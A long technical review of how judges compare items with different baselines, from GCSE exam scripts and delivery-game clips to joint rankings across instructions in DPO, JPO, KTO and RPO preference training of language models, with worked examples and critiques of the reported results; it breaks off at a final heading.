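Benton, Leech and Hughes (2020), in *Does comparative judgement of scripts provide an effective means of maintaining standards*, split a 100-mark GCSE maths exam into two 50-mark halves. The same 16,345 students averaged 30.2 marks on one half and 25.2 on the other, so the second half was harder by 5 marks. Six experienced markers then judged 50 pairs each, with one script from each half in every pair. When the marks were equal, they preferred the script from the harder half about 80% of the time. Their choices were evenly split when the script from the easier half had 3.4 more marks (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 4.3), which means they allowed for only about two-thirds of the difference in difficulty.

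This shortfall can greatly affect a single comparison. On a curve that passes through 80% at equal marks and 50% at a 3.4-mark difference, the script from the harder half has about a 35% chance of winning at the true difference of 5 marks. A judge who allowed fully for difficulty would choose it 50% of the time, and one who made no allowance would choose it about 12% of the time.

The judges' own accounts suggest why they only partly allowed for the difference in difficulty. In a survey, some said they focused on the number of correct answers, while others tried to match questions of similar difficulty across the two halves. One found the task hard and said it would be easier to compare answers to the same question. In *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements*, judges who thought aloud also sometimes re-marked the scripts or went through them question by question.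 Judges who count correct answers are assessing the script itself, without allowing for how hard the questions were, so a mixture of these strategies could produce a partial allowance for difficulty.

Examiners did better with essays. Benton and colleagues used two GCSE English literature questions, one about a Priestley play and one about an Orwell novel. The 145 students who answered both scored 9.3 percentage points lower on the Orwell question. Six markers judged 300 pairs of essays and treated the Orwell question as 11.9 points harder (confidence interval 6.8 to 17.0). The researchers conclude that the markers could allow for differences in difficulty.

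But essay marks depend on how strictly the markers apply the scheme, so lower marks don't necessarily mean a harder question. Suppose students wrote equally good essays on both books, but the markers were stricter with the Orwell essays. Judges who ignored the questions and compared only the quality of the writing would still appear to have allowed correctly for the questions' difficulty. The maths study is a cleaner test because its marks depend less on the markers' judgement. The wording of the task may also have mattered, since the essay judges had to choose the better essay "in response to the question", while the maths judges had to choose on overall quality.

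The Ofqual study is larger, with 17 exercises involving 24 English and 24 maths examiners. Its scripts come from a national test whose overlapping questions give a reliable measure of each booklet's difficulty. For simplified pairs, the researchers sampled up to 300 scripts from each booklet. For the method with quality scores, they used one script for each mark, or 40 per maths booklet. They told the judges to decide before starting which booklet was harder and to keep this in mind.

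In English, the judges' estimates differed from the statistical ones by no more than 1 mark out of 25 on average, but the English booklets were equally difficult, so judges who ignored difficulty would have done just as well. In maths, the average difference was between 1 and 2 marks out of 50. The researchers looked for bias at the few grade boundaries where the maths booklets differed by more than 1.5 marks. When the new booklet was easier, the judges on average treated it as harder, whichever method the researchers used. When the new booklet was harder, simplified pairs gave roughly the right allowance for difficulty, but repeated comparisons of the same scripts allowed too little.

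The researchers conclude that they found bias "more often than not". However, the papers differed in difficulty by only about 2 marks, and judges may be unable to see differences that small. That would explain a failure to allow for difficulty, but not an adjustment in the wrong direction. The confidence intervals also don't account for which judges were chosen, so these few cases are weak evidence about examiners in general.

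Differences in content may be a bigger obstacle than differences in difficulty. *The Accuracy and Validity of the Simplified Pairs Method of Comparative Judgement* found that judged difficulty closely matched actual difficulty in maths. The Ofqual researchers found a worse match in science, where the two papers covered largely different material. They add that the statistical benchmark for science may have been unreliable, so it is unclear how much of the mismatch came from the judges.

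### Choosing between unlike products

Consumer researchers have studied comparisons between things that have much less in common than two science papers. Someone choosing between two cameras can compare their lenses and weight. A camera and a bicycle share few such features, so the buyer has to use more general criteria, such as which would be more fun or more useful. Johnson (1984), in *Consumer Choice Strategies for Comparing Noncomparable Alternatives*, found that people did turn to more abstract criteria in such cases, and that they relied more on an overall evaluation of each product and less on comparing individual features. Annotators may do something similar when they justify a joint ranking by saying that one response at least answered its question.

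If annotators evaluate each response separately and then compare the results, a joint ranking is close to a pair of ratings. They then lose some of the help a side-by-side comparison gives, such as in noticing that one summary omits a fact the other includes.

Johnson (1989) argues in *The Differential Processing of Product Category and Noncomparable Choice Alternatives* that people choosing between single products of different kinds have to construct their criteria as they go. This could make them easier to influence. Bettman and Sujan (1987) tested this in *Effects of Framing on Evaluation of Comparable and Noncomparable Alternatives* by bringing a particular criterion to people's minds before they evaluated products. The criterion influenced only novices when the products were comparable, but it influenced experts as well when they were not. They suggest that the important difference may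 be whether people already have a criterion, rather than what kinds of products they compare.

The wording of the instructions may therefore matter more for joint rankings than for conditional ones, and hiring experts may not solve the problem. However, shoppers can want whatever they like, so a change in their preferences isn't an error. Examiners have a mark scheme and a shared idea of good work, which should leave less room for such influence.

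### Examiners and annotators

The annotators in the study by Bansal and colleagues had fewer advantages than the examiners, who were experienced markers working within one subject. The examiners' median time per comparison in the two Cambridge studies ranged from about 1.5 to 8.6 minutes, while the annotators averaged at most 36 seconds. The annotators' task was easier in one respect. A model's response is usually much shorter than a script and answers only one request, whereas an examiner may have to weigh better algebra against worse trigonometry.

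The two kinds of study also estimate very different numbers of offsets. Benton and colleagues used 300 verdicts to estimate one difference between two maths papers, and the result was still uncertain by about a mark either way. Bansal and colleagues had thousands of instructions, each in only about two joint rankings. Combining evidence from similar instructions reduces random error but cannot remove a bias the annotators share. If they consistently favour responses to easy instructions, a model trained on more labels will only learn that preference more precisely.

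Whether that preference is a mistake depends on what the scores are for. An exam grade describes the student, so a good attempt at a hard question deserves credit. A user who asks a model for help may care only whether the answer works, and a correct answer to an easy question can be more useful than an impressive but wrong answer to a hard one. Annotators need to know whether to judge the quality of the attempt or the usefulness of the answer, and the form Bansal and colleagues used does not specify this.

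Researchers could also borrow the exam boards' benchmark. They could have the same group of models answer pairs of instructions with checkable answers, such as maths problems, and use the success rates to measure the difference in difficulty. Annotators could then jointly rank some of the responses without seeing the success rates. This would show how much annotators allow for difficulty, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

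## Judging clips of behaviour that begin in different situations

Human feedback included comparisons between different situations before anyone applied it to chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari game players without giving them the score. Instead, a person watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. The clips generally began in different states, so one might show a robot in mid-stride and the other a robot that had already fallen over.

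Earlier work assumed that researchers could reset the system to any state, which would let both clips start from the same point. Christiano and colleagues did not assume this. They say that different starting points complicate "the interpretation of human comparisons" but that their algorithm can handle the difficulty.

### From clips to rewards

Annotators could choose either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers counted a tie as half a preference for each clip and discarded the pairs that annotators couldn't compare. The reward model predicted a reward for every moment of a clip, and the Bradley-Terry formula used each clip's total. The researchers also assumed that 10% of answers were random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

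With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight robot tasks. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than an agent trained on the real score, because annotators rewarded any progress towards passing other cars.

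These results show that training can work when clips start from different states, but not how much the different starts harm it, because no comparison group used pairs of clips with the same starting state. The closest evidence is a comparison with simulated annotators that always chose the clip with more true reward. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to about equally useful, except on one task where human labels did clearly better. This comparison can't separate any errors caused by different starting points from other human errors.

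### Two ways to judge a clip

An annotator comparing clips that start in different states can judge how well things went, or how well the agent did given where it started. Christiano and colleagues asked their contractors to judge how well things went, by picking the clip in which "better things happen" and ignoring how the agent got into its situation. For example, it didn't matter if one player had more lives left.

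Reinforcement learning researchers have a precise version of each criterion. The partial return of a clip is the sum of the rewards during it. Regret measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. Write V*(s) for the highest total reward an agent could still collect from state s. If actions have predictable results, then

regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)].

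An agent that makes no mistakes has a regret of 0, however bad its situation. Where chance plays a part, regret uses the expected result of each action, so buying an overpriced lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

Suppose each move a delivery van makes costs $1 on a road and $2 on bricks, and the move that reaches its destination earns $50 and ends the task. In clip A, the van starts four road moves from the destination and drives three moves in the wrong direction. In clip B, it starts in a bricked area and takes the shortest way out, three moves over bricks, which leaves it four road moves from the destination.

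| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible total from the start | 47 | 41 |
| Partial return | −3 | −6 |
| Best possible total from the end | 44 | 47 |
| Regret | 6 | 0 |

Clip A has the higher partial return because its three moves had smaller penalties. But clip B has the lower regret, because its van made the best move each time, while the van in clip A wasted three moves and will need three more to get back. An annotator will therefore prefer A if judging by partial return and B if judging by regret.

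Much of this disagreement goes away when both clips start in the same state, because V*(start) is then the same for both. If both clips also end the task, no further reward is available after either one, and the two criteria give the same ranking.

In later work on language models, the instruction roughly corresponds to the starting state and the response to a single action. A language model can answer the same prompt any number of times, so researchers can easily give both responses the same starting point, which was difficult with a robot. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) lists five such projects from 2019 to 2022, including InstructGPT and ChatGPT, in which each "clip" was one step long. Joint rankings, which compare responses to different instructions, again involve different starting points.

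### Which criterion people follow

Knox and colleagues also tested which criterion better predicts human choices. They taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to play a delivery game much like the example above, on a 10-by-10 grid with rewards expressed in dollars. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, each three moves long. Some pairs started in the same state and others didn't. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which partial return and regret disagree.

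Of 143 workers, the researchers removed 58 who did poorly on a comprehension test and 35 who had preferred running into a sheep, the worst outcome in the game. The other 50 gave 1,812 usable preferences. The researchers measured how well each criterion predicted these preferences, using the same kind of loss as in reward model training. The last column shows each loss as the typical probability that the model gave to the worker's actual answer.

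| Prediction based on | Loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Best-fitting mix of start value, partial return and end value | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicts best, but none of these models predicts individual choices very well. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because workers could also answer "same", and no model of this kind can do better than chance on those answers. The gap between partial return and regret would presumably be smaller on pairs picked at random, because the two would disagree less often.

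The best-fitting mix is more informative for joint rankings. Regret gives equal weight to the start value, the partial return and the end value, with the start value counting against the clip. In the workers' choices, the end value had 94% as much weight as the partial return, but the start value had only 53%. So the workers looked ahead almost fully but made only about half the proper allowance for where the van began. The maths examiners also allowed only partly for difficulty. An average of one half could mean that every worker made half the allowance, or that some made all of it and others none.

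The delivery workers also knew the exact value of every coin and roadblock, whereas annotators of text have no list of values to work from. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors which events to count, so the contractors' judgments may have followed partial return more closely than the delivery workers' did.

### Treating one criterion as the other

Reward models built on partial return often work even if people judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why. A model trained this way learns the advantage of each action, which is the negative of its regret. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and all others are below 0. An agent that treats advantages as rewards will therefore still choose the best actions, and it learns faster because each mistake is penalised immediately.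 This may partly explain what happened in Enduro, where annotators gave credit for progress before it earned any points.

Errors in the learned advantages can still cause trouble. For example, if an error makes going round in a circle earn slightly more than 0, the agent may circle forever instead of finishing the task. Treating advantages as rewards changed the agent's performance in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs.

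The same paper applies this to chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next reply, without considering the rest of the conversation. This looks short-sighted if the score measures only the immediate benefit. It makes more sense if annotators judge by regret, because their verdicts already take into account where the conversation is heading. The annotator who liked a clarifying question about chili recipes was arguably judging this way, since the question contained no recipe. So the two criteria can disagree even when the instruction is fixed, if the conversation continues.

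Other researchers have proposed criteria between the two. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes that people add the partial return to the value they expect from the end state, without subtracting the value of the start state. The two delivery clips would then tie at 41 if the annotator expected perfect driving after the clips end. *SP3O* (2026) drops the assumption that annotators know what perfect behaviour looks like. They only need to understand how the agent they are watching tends to behave, which they can learn from the clips.

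### Changing the annotators' criterion

Researchers can try to make people use a particular criterion instead of working out which one they already use. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this in the delivery game. They displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, taught people to calculate one of the two, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage people to judge by partial return, and which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage them to judge by regret.

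| Change | Criterion | People in the group | Choices moved towards it? | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the figure | Partial return | 39 | Yes | Better |
| Display the figure | Regret | 43 | Yes | Better |
| Teach the criterion | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Worse |
| Teach the criterion | Regret | 10 | Yes | Better |
| Teach it, then switch to a new game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Better |
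| Teach it, then switch to a new game | Regret | 10 | No | Better |
| Change the question | Partial return | 9 | Slightly | Better |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Better |

Showing people the figure works, but is only possible in experiments, because it requires knowing the true rewards in advance. Teaching had a strong effect within the same game. In a new game, people who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating, and their choices matched regret no better than untrained people's did. There was also less room for improvement, since untrained people's choices already tended to follow regret.

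Changing the question is easy, but it had the least effect and can have unintended ones. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with", hoping that they would consider both the rewards along the way and where the van ended up. The only significant shift was towards regret, which that question wasn't meant to encourage. With nine or ten people per group, small effects are easy to miss.

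Joint rankings face a further problem, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues define their comparisons as between clips that start in the same state. If every pair they showed people met that definition, the value of the starting state cancelled out, and the experiments tested only whether people look ahead from the end of a clip. It remains open whether wording or training can make people allow for different starting points, which the delivery workers did only by half.

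### The two questions in a joint ranking

The questions "Which pair is better?" and "Which response better answers its own instruction?" differ in the same way as partial return and regret. Let s(x, y) be the value that response y has for the person who gave instruction x, and let s*(x) be the value of the best possible response. Answering the first question means comparing s(x, y) across the two pairs, while answering the second means comparing s(x, y) − s*(x), which is the negative of regret.

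Suppose one user asks for a week of dinners that avoid nuts and gets a usable but dull plan, which scores 6 out of a possible 10. Another user asks how many grams are in an ounce and gets the right number, which scores 3 out of a possible 3. The dinner plan and its instruction are the better pair, by 6 to 3, but the conversion answers its own instruction better, because it gets the full score while the dinner plan falls 4 short. An annotator who made only half the allowance for the instruction, like the average delivery worker, would subtract half of each maximum, 5 from the dinner plan and 1.5 from the conversion, and so would narrowly prefer the conversion, by 1.5 to 1.

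The term s*(x) depends only on the instruction, so it is an instruction offset. Both questions therefore give the same conditional rankings, but a reward model trained on their joint rankings learns different offsets. Under the question about each response's own instruction, every perfect answer gets the same score, however trivial the request, while under the question about pairs, a perfect answer to a trivial request can score below a mediocre answer to an important one. If some annotators answer one question and some the other, the model will learn a compromise that matches neither. The form used by Bansal and colleagues made such a mix more likely, because it explained one question and ended with the other.

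"Better answers its own instruction" can mean two things. Regret compares a response with the best possible one, so a failed proof of a hard theorem has high regret. An examiner might instead compare the proof with what students usually manage. *SP3O* assumes that people judge an agent against its own usual behaviour, which is closer to the examiner's approach.

A form for joint rankings could include examples to explain its standard, as Christiano and colleagues did for Atari. They told contractors to treat a clip as average play if the player was already dead at the start. The equivalent for text is an instruction that no response can satisfy, such as a request for next week's lottery numbers. A polite explanation that nobody can know them does little to help the user, but it is the best possible answer.

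## Training language models on comparisons across instructions

The same loss can train a reward model on either joint or conditional rankings. DPO is less flexible because the score it computes from the language model's probabilities leaves out a term that depends on the instruction. Several methods from 2024 still train language models on comparisons across instructions, and they handle the missing term in different ways.

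### Why DPO needs both responses to answer the same instruction

Write x for an instruction, y for a response, r(x, y) for the response's score and β for the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model in the usual RLHF objective. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result, which is that the best model under this objective gives each response the probability

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

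This takes the reference model's probability and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score. The products no longer add up to 1, so the formula divides them by their sum over all possible responses, Z(x). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The first term is the DPO score, which anyone with access to both models can compute. Computing the second term, β log Z(x), would require a sum over every response the model could write. This doesn't matter in a conditional ranking, because both scores contain the same β log Z(x), which cancels. In a joint ranking the instructions differ, so these terms, called instruction offsets, generally differ too and don't cancel.

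Take the fruit and beach responses again, with their original scores. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model has only two possible responses to each instruction, which it writes equally often. The best model then looks like this:

| Response | Score | β log Z(x) | DPO score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fruit list | 2.0 | 1.51 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Flawed fruit list | 0.5 | 1.51 | −1.01 | 18% |
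| Beach activities | 1.0 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 88% |
| Sunscreen advice | −1.0 | 0.43 | −1.43 | 12% |

The DPO scores are as far apart as the true scores for responses to the same instruction, but not for responses to different instructions. For example, the correct fruit list should beat the beach activities 73% of the time, but the DPO scores predict 48%.

Training on that joint verdict while ignoring the missing term could harm the model. To predict 73%, the model would have to make the correct fruit list 2.7 times as probable as the list of beach activities. Since no probability can exceed 100%, the beach activities could have at most 37%, and the model would give the advice about sunscreen at least 63% of the time. A reward model could fit the same verdict by raising both fruit scores, but a language model can't raise the probability of every response to an instruction at once.

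### What the missing term measures

The term β log Z(x) is the highest value of the RLHF objective that any model can reach on instruction x, counting both the score and the penalty for drift. It approaches the score of the best response as β shrinks toward zero, and the average score of the reference model's responses as β grows. For the fruit instruction it is 1.51, between the average score of 1.25 and the best score of 2.

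A DPO score is therefore a response's true score minus what a model could achieve on that instruction, which is similar to negative regret. The loss can leave out the subtracted term when annotators pick the response that better answers its own instruction, because they have already subtracted something like it and DPO scores are the right quantity to compare. The loss needs the term if annotators instead pick the more valuable instruction-response pair.

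If annotators judged by value, the honest response to the request for next week's lottery numbers, that nobody can know them, would lose to almost any useful answer. Training with DPO scores would then lower the probability of that response and raise the total probability of all others, including invented numbers. This problem would not arise if annotators judged the response against its own instruction, but the evidence from maths examiners and delivery workers suggests that people only partly make such allowances.

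### The JPO loss

Bansal and colleagues replace the probability of a response given its instruction with the probability of the whole pair, p(x, y). Write w for the preferred pair and l for the other. The JPO loss is

L = −E[ log σ( β log[p_θ(x_w, y_w) / p_ref(x_w, y_w)] − β log[p_θ(x_l, y_l) / p_ref(x_l, y_l)] ) ],

where p_θ is the model in training and E is the average over all comparisons. A language model can assign a probability to any text, including an instruction, and p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x). The expression inside σ therefore splits into response terms,

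β log[p_θ(y_w | x_w) / p_ref(y_w | x_w)] − β log[p_θ(y_l | x_l) / p_ref(y_l | x_l)],

plus instruction terms,

β log[p_θ(x_w) / p_ref(x_w)] − β log[p_θ(x_l) / p_ref(x_l)].

If x_w = x_l, the instruction terms cancel, leaving the same response terms as in the DPO loss. JPO therefore reduces to DPO on conditional rankings, so it can train on a mixture of both kinds of label.

The paper omits the minus sign from the loss, in both the 2024 and published versions, and states that training minimises it. Minimising the loss as printed would teach the model to prefer the rejected pair. This is surely a misprint, since the trained models improved.

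The researchers describe the instruction terms as a correction factor. In principle they are the right correction. Imagine that the model writes the instruction as well as the response, and apply the RLHF objective to the pair. The best model is then

p(x, y) = p_ref(x, y) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / C,

with a single constant C for all pairs, which cancels from every comparison. Adding up over responses gives p(x) = p_ref(x) · Z(x)/C. The instruction term for x is therefore β log Z(x) minus a shared constant, which is just what DPO leaves out.

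In the fruit and beach example, suppose the reference model assigns both instructions the same probability. The best JPO model then gives the fruit instruction about three times the probability of the beach instruction. This accounts for the gap between the instructions and leaves the good responses at 82% and 88%. If annotators instead judged each response against what was achievable on its own instruction, the instruction probabilities wouldn't need to change.

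Training may not reach this solution in practice, because the model can also fit a verdict by changing the probability of the instruction instead of the response. Suppose a Reddit post has 300 tokens (words or parts of words) and its summary has 30. Raising the log-probability of every token by 0.01 adds 3 to the log-probability of the post and 0.3 to that of the summary. Much of the training could go into making some posts more probable than others, which doesn't help someone who supplies the post and wants a summary.

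It therefore matters whether the training software counts the instruction's tokens. Counting them makes no difference for conditional rankings, and DPO software usually leaves them out. Bansal and colleagues took their DPO code from TRL, a widely used library. If their JPO code also left the tokens out, the experiments tested DPO scores across instructions rather than the loss in the paper. This is worth checking before building on the results, because the two losses require different questions on the annotation form.

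### Labels without pairs

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, requires only a label of good or bad for each response, with no comparisons between responses. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

*Relative Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the KTO loss with an explicit reference point. Let d(x, y) be the DPO score of response y to instruction x, and let the reference point z be the average DPO score of the current model's own responses to many instructions. By default, the loss is 1 − σ(d − z) for a good response and 1 − σ(z − d) for a bad one, so training pushes the scores of good responses above z and those of bad responses below it.

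KTO uses the same z for every instruction, so it compares responses across instructions without ranking them jointly. This only partly corrects for the missing term, β log Z(x). If z were averaged separately for each instruction, the term would cancel exactly, and d − z would measure how much better a response is than what the model usually writes for that instruction. Because KTO uses one average for all instructions, the terms cancel only on average.

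Labels that contradict the model also affect training less under KTO than under DPO. When a preferred response trails the rejected one by 3, the DPO loss has a slope of 0.95, close to its maximum. When a good response lies 3 below z, the slope of the KTO loss is only 0.045. Labels that fit very badly therefore have little effect on KTO training, which helps if the labels are wrong but hurts if they correctly identify the model's worst mistakes.

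Labels of "good" or "bad" can't show which of two good responses is better. Researchers also often make these labels from conditional rankings by marking the winner "good" and the loser "bad", so the better of two terrible responses is labeled "good".

### Results with Mistral-7B

Bansal and colleagues tested JPO on Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate responses from the dataset, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then trained copies of the SFT model on GPT-3.5's verdicts from their annotation study, using the conditional verdicts for DPO and both the conditional and joint verdicts for the main JPO run. Both runs used the same penalty β, batch size and number of passes through the data.

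For the test, each model answered 500 new instructions, and GPT-3.5 compared its responses with the ones people had preferred in the original dataset. The researchers averaged the resulting win rates over three training runs and three sampling temperatures, which control how randomly a model picks its words.

| Training | TL;DR | Anthropic-Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| DPO, conditional labels | 67.7% | 71.7% |
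| KTO | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| JPO, joint labels only | 71.7% | 69.0% |
| JPO, conditional and joint labels | 72.9% | 75.0% |

The main JPO run beat DPO by 5.2 points on TL;DR and 3.3 on Anthropic-Helpful, but it had about twice as much preference data. It used 14,900 verdicts to DPO's 7,200 on TL;DR, and 17,900 to DPO's 9,400 on Anthropic-Helpful. Because both methods made the same number of passes over their data, JPO also made about twice as many updates to the model.

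Another run on TL;DR addresses this objection. The researchers trained JPO on half conditional and half joint labels, with the same total number of labels as DPO, and it still reached 71.9%. Replacing half of the conditional labels with joint ones thus gained 4.2 points, and doubling the amount of data added only one more.

The case for joint labels is weaker on Anthropic-Helpful. Joint labels alone did 2.7 points worse than conditional labels alone. Combining them did better than either, though some of that gain may come from having more data. The results may differ between the datasets because joint labels are most useful when the tasks are similar. The qualities that make a good summary of one post largely apply to the next, but learning to answer a question about coffee beans may not help a model answer one about hummingbirds.

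The TL;DR result with joint labels alone is also surprising because the joint rankings included only one response to each instruction. The model was therefore never trained on which of two summaries of the same post was better. It must have learned general features of good summaries from comparisons between summaries of different posts.

On TL;DR, training on more joint labels raised the win rate at the lowest temperature from 42.4% with 100 comparisons to 71.7% with 9,000, but the rate changed by less than a percentage point beyond 4,000. The SFT model scored 46.6% at that temperature, so training on 100 comparisons apparently made it worse, though a 4-point gap on 500 instructions could be chance. The paper lists only 7,700 joint TL;DR verdicts with a winner, so the source of the other 1,300 of the 9,000 comparisons is unclear.

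A larger concern is that GPT-3.5 both labelled the training data and judged the results, so a model can win by learning GPT-3.5's preferences, such as for certain phrases or longer responses. DPO also trained on GPT-3.5's labels, so this alone can't explain all of JPO's advantage. But the joint labels may reflect those preferences more strongly, because two responses to different instructions have little content in common and the loose joint prompt let GPT-3.5 judge them by its general preferences about prose. GPT-3.5 may then have applied the same preferences in the test.

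The annotation study gives some reason to suspect this. Joint verdicts on TL;DR had the lowest agreement, both among people and between people and GPT-3.5, yet joint verdicts improved training most on TL;DR. This is unusual if the test measures quality as people see it. A few hundred human comparisons of the DPO and JPO summaries would show whether the 5.2-point difference holds for human readers.

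On TL;DR, the gap between JPO and KTO is too small to show clearly which is better. The main JPO run led KTO by 1.5 percentage points, and the equal-size JPO run led it by 0.5. A win rate of about 72% on 500 instructions has a standard error of 2 points, although repeating the test on the same instructions at three temperatures makes the difference between methods less uncertain. On Anthropic-Helpful, JPO led by 3.5 points.

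### Relative Preference Optimization

Yin and colleagues also train on comparisons across instructions, but without asking people to make them. Their method, Relative Preference Optimization (RPO), assumes a response that won its conditional ranking is better than one that lost a conditional ranking for a different instruction.

The researchers give an example with two instructions, "Explain the concept of photosynthesis" and "Describe the importance of sunlight in plant growth", each with a preferred and a rejected answer. DPO compares the preferred photosynthesis answer only with the rejected answer to the same instruction. RPO also compares it with the rejected sunlight answer, on the grounds that the two topics overlap. The researchers say that a poor answer to the second instruction is then also treated as less suitable for the first. The loss doesn't quite do this, because it lowers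 the probability of the rejected sunlight answer only as a response to its own instruction.

RPO builds a contrast matrix for each small batch of training data. The rows are preferred responses, the columns are rejected ones, and each cell holds the difference between the two DPO scores. With eight instructions, the matrix has 64 cells. The eight on the diagonal are the conditional rankings that DPO would use, and the other 56 compare responses to different instructions.

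The method then weights each cell by how similar its two instructions are. A small language model turns each instruction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine similarity between two lists is 1 for identical instructions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The weight in row i and column j is

ω_ij = exp(−(1 − cos_ij)/τ) / (sum of the same expression over row i),

and the loss is the average of −log σ(ω_ij × difference in DPO scores) over all cells. A lower τ concentrates the weight on similar instructions. The formula printed in the paper appears to give similar instructions less weight, because it uses the same symbol for cosine and cosine distance, but the published code subtracts the similarity from 1 and gives them more.

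Suppose a row contains the response's own instruction, one related instruction with a similarity of 0.5, and six unrelated ones. With τ = 0.5, the weights are 0.46 for its own instruction, 0.17 for the related one and 0.06 for each unrelated one. Together, the six unrelated instructions have 37% of the weight.

The researchers also use these weights to justify leaving out Z(x). They argue that similar instructions have similar values of Z(x), and that where the values differ, the low weight limits the harm. This is a reasonable approximation for the instructions about photosynthesis and sunlight, but similarly worded instructions can differ in difficulty. "What were last week's lottery numbers?" and "What will next week's lottery numbers be?" would get a high similarity, although a model with access to the results could answer only the first. The researchers acknowledge that treating Z(x)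 as constant is a limitation and suggest that a neural network could estimate it for each instruction.

### How strong the RPO results are

Yin and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and two Llama 2 models on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, and Mistral-7B on summaries. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' responses with the preferred responses in each dataset. They also tested the Mistral dialogue model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 varied instructions. For the shuffled version of RPO, they separated the preferred responses from the rejected ones and shuffled them, so that a batch would rarely contain both responses to the same instruction.

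| Test | DPO | KTO | RPO, shuffled | RPO, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Llama 2 7B | 63.7% | 67.8% | 61.3% | 68.8% |
| Dialogue, Llama 2 13B | 63.3% | 71.5% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Dialogue, Mistral-7B | 72.3% | 61.1% | 75.0% | 78.5% |
| Summaries, Mistral-7B | 48.8% | 39.5% | 50.4% | 50.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Mistral-7B | 30.8% | 15.1% | 31.2% | 38.9% |

Paired RPO beat DPO in all five tests. Even the shuffled version, which had almost no conditional comparisons in any batch, beat DPO in four. All methods used the same amount of labelled data, so RPO didn't have the data advantage that JPO's main run had.

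However, the win rates for dialogue and summaries come from only 256 comparisons each. On Mistral-7B dialogues, paired RPO won 201 and DPO won 185. If the two results were independent, the difference of 6.3 percentage points would have a standard error of 3.8. The researchers also compared different settings on the test dialogues and then reported results for the chosen settings on the same dialogues, which tends to inflate the new method's results.

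Yin and colleagues also tried two simpler weightings, and both did slightly worse than DPO. Weighting all 64 cells equally gave 175 wins out of 256. Giving each response's own instruction 80% of the weight and splitting the rest equally among the others gave 179. They conclude that only comparisons between related instructions help.

The weights make this explanation doubtful. Eight instructions from a broad collection of dialogues will seldom be closely related. When most of them are unrelated, the similarity method gives a response's own instruction about half of the weight, which is between what the two simple schemes give it. It is strange that a compromise between two schemes that lost to DPO beat DPO comfortably. The shuffled version's result is even stranger. With τ = 0.75, a related instruction gets only about twice the weight of an unrelated one, so the weights are nearly equal,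 yet this version won 192 comparisons, 17 more than the run with equal weights.

Chance may explain part of RPO's advantage over DPO, and a weaker penalty may explain another part. RPO's weights multiply β inside σ, so a weight of 0.46 reduces a β of 0.1 to 0.046 for the conditional comparisons. DPO also did better with lower β in this experiment, with a win rate of 58.6% at 0.8, 64.9% at 0.5 and 72.3% at 0.1. RPO with β at 0.8 reached 63.7%, about the same as DPO with β at 0.5. DPO can get a weaker penalty simply by lowering β, so a DPO run with β at 0.05 would test whether the penalty explains some of RPO's advantage.

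The same issue affects the run with equal weights. The text gives each cell a weight of 1/8, but the published code defaults to 1 when it has no similarity data. If the run used that default, its comparisons had eight times the intended β, and its poor result is weak evidence about unrelated instructions.

Other results do support RPO. On Llama 2 7B, all nine tested combinations of similarity model and τ beat DPO, by 1.6 to 5.1 points. The Mistral win rate also rose from 71.5% with two instructions per batch to 78.5% with eight, as one would expect if the extra comparisons are useful. Measuring the similarity of whole pairs instead of instructions raised the dialogue result to 80.9% but lowered the AlpacaEval 2.0 result from 38.9% to 35.5%.

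KTO's results are a reason for caution about all these comparisons. With Mistral-7B, Yin and colleagues found KTO 11 points behind DPO on dialogue and 9 points behind on summaries. Bansal and colleagues used the same base model and closely related data, but found KTO level with DPO on dialogue and almost 4 points ahead on summaries. The two teams used different judges and settings, and those choices evidently change the scores by more than the few points that separate the methods.

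### New joint labels or recombined old ones

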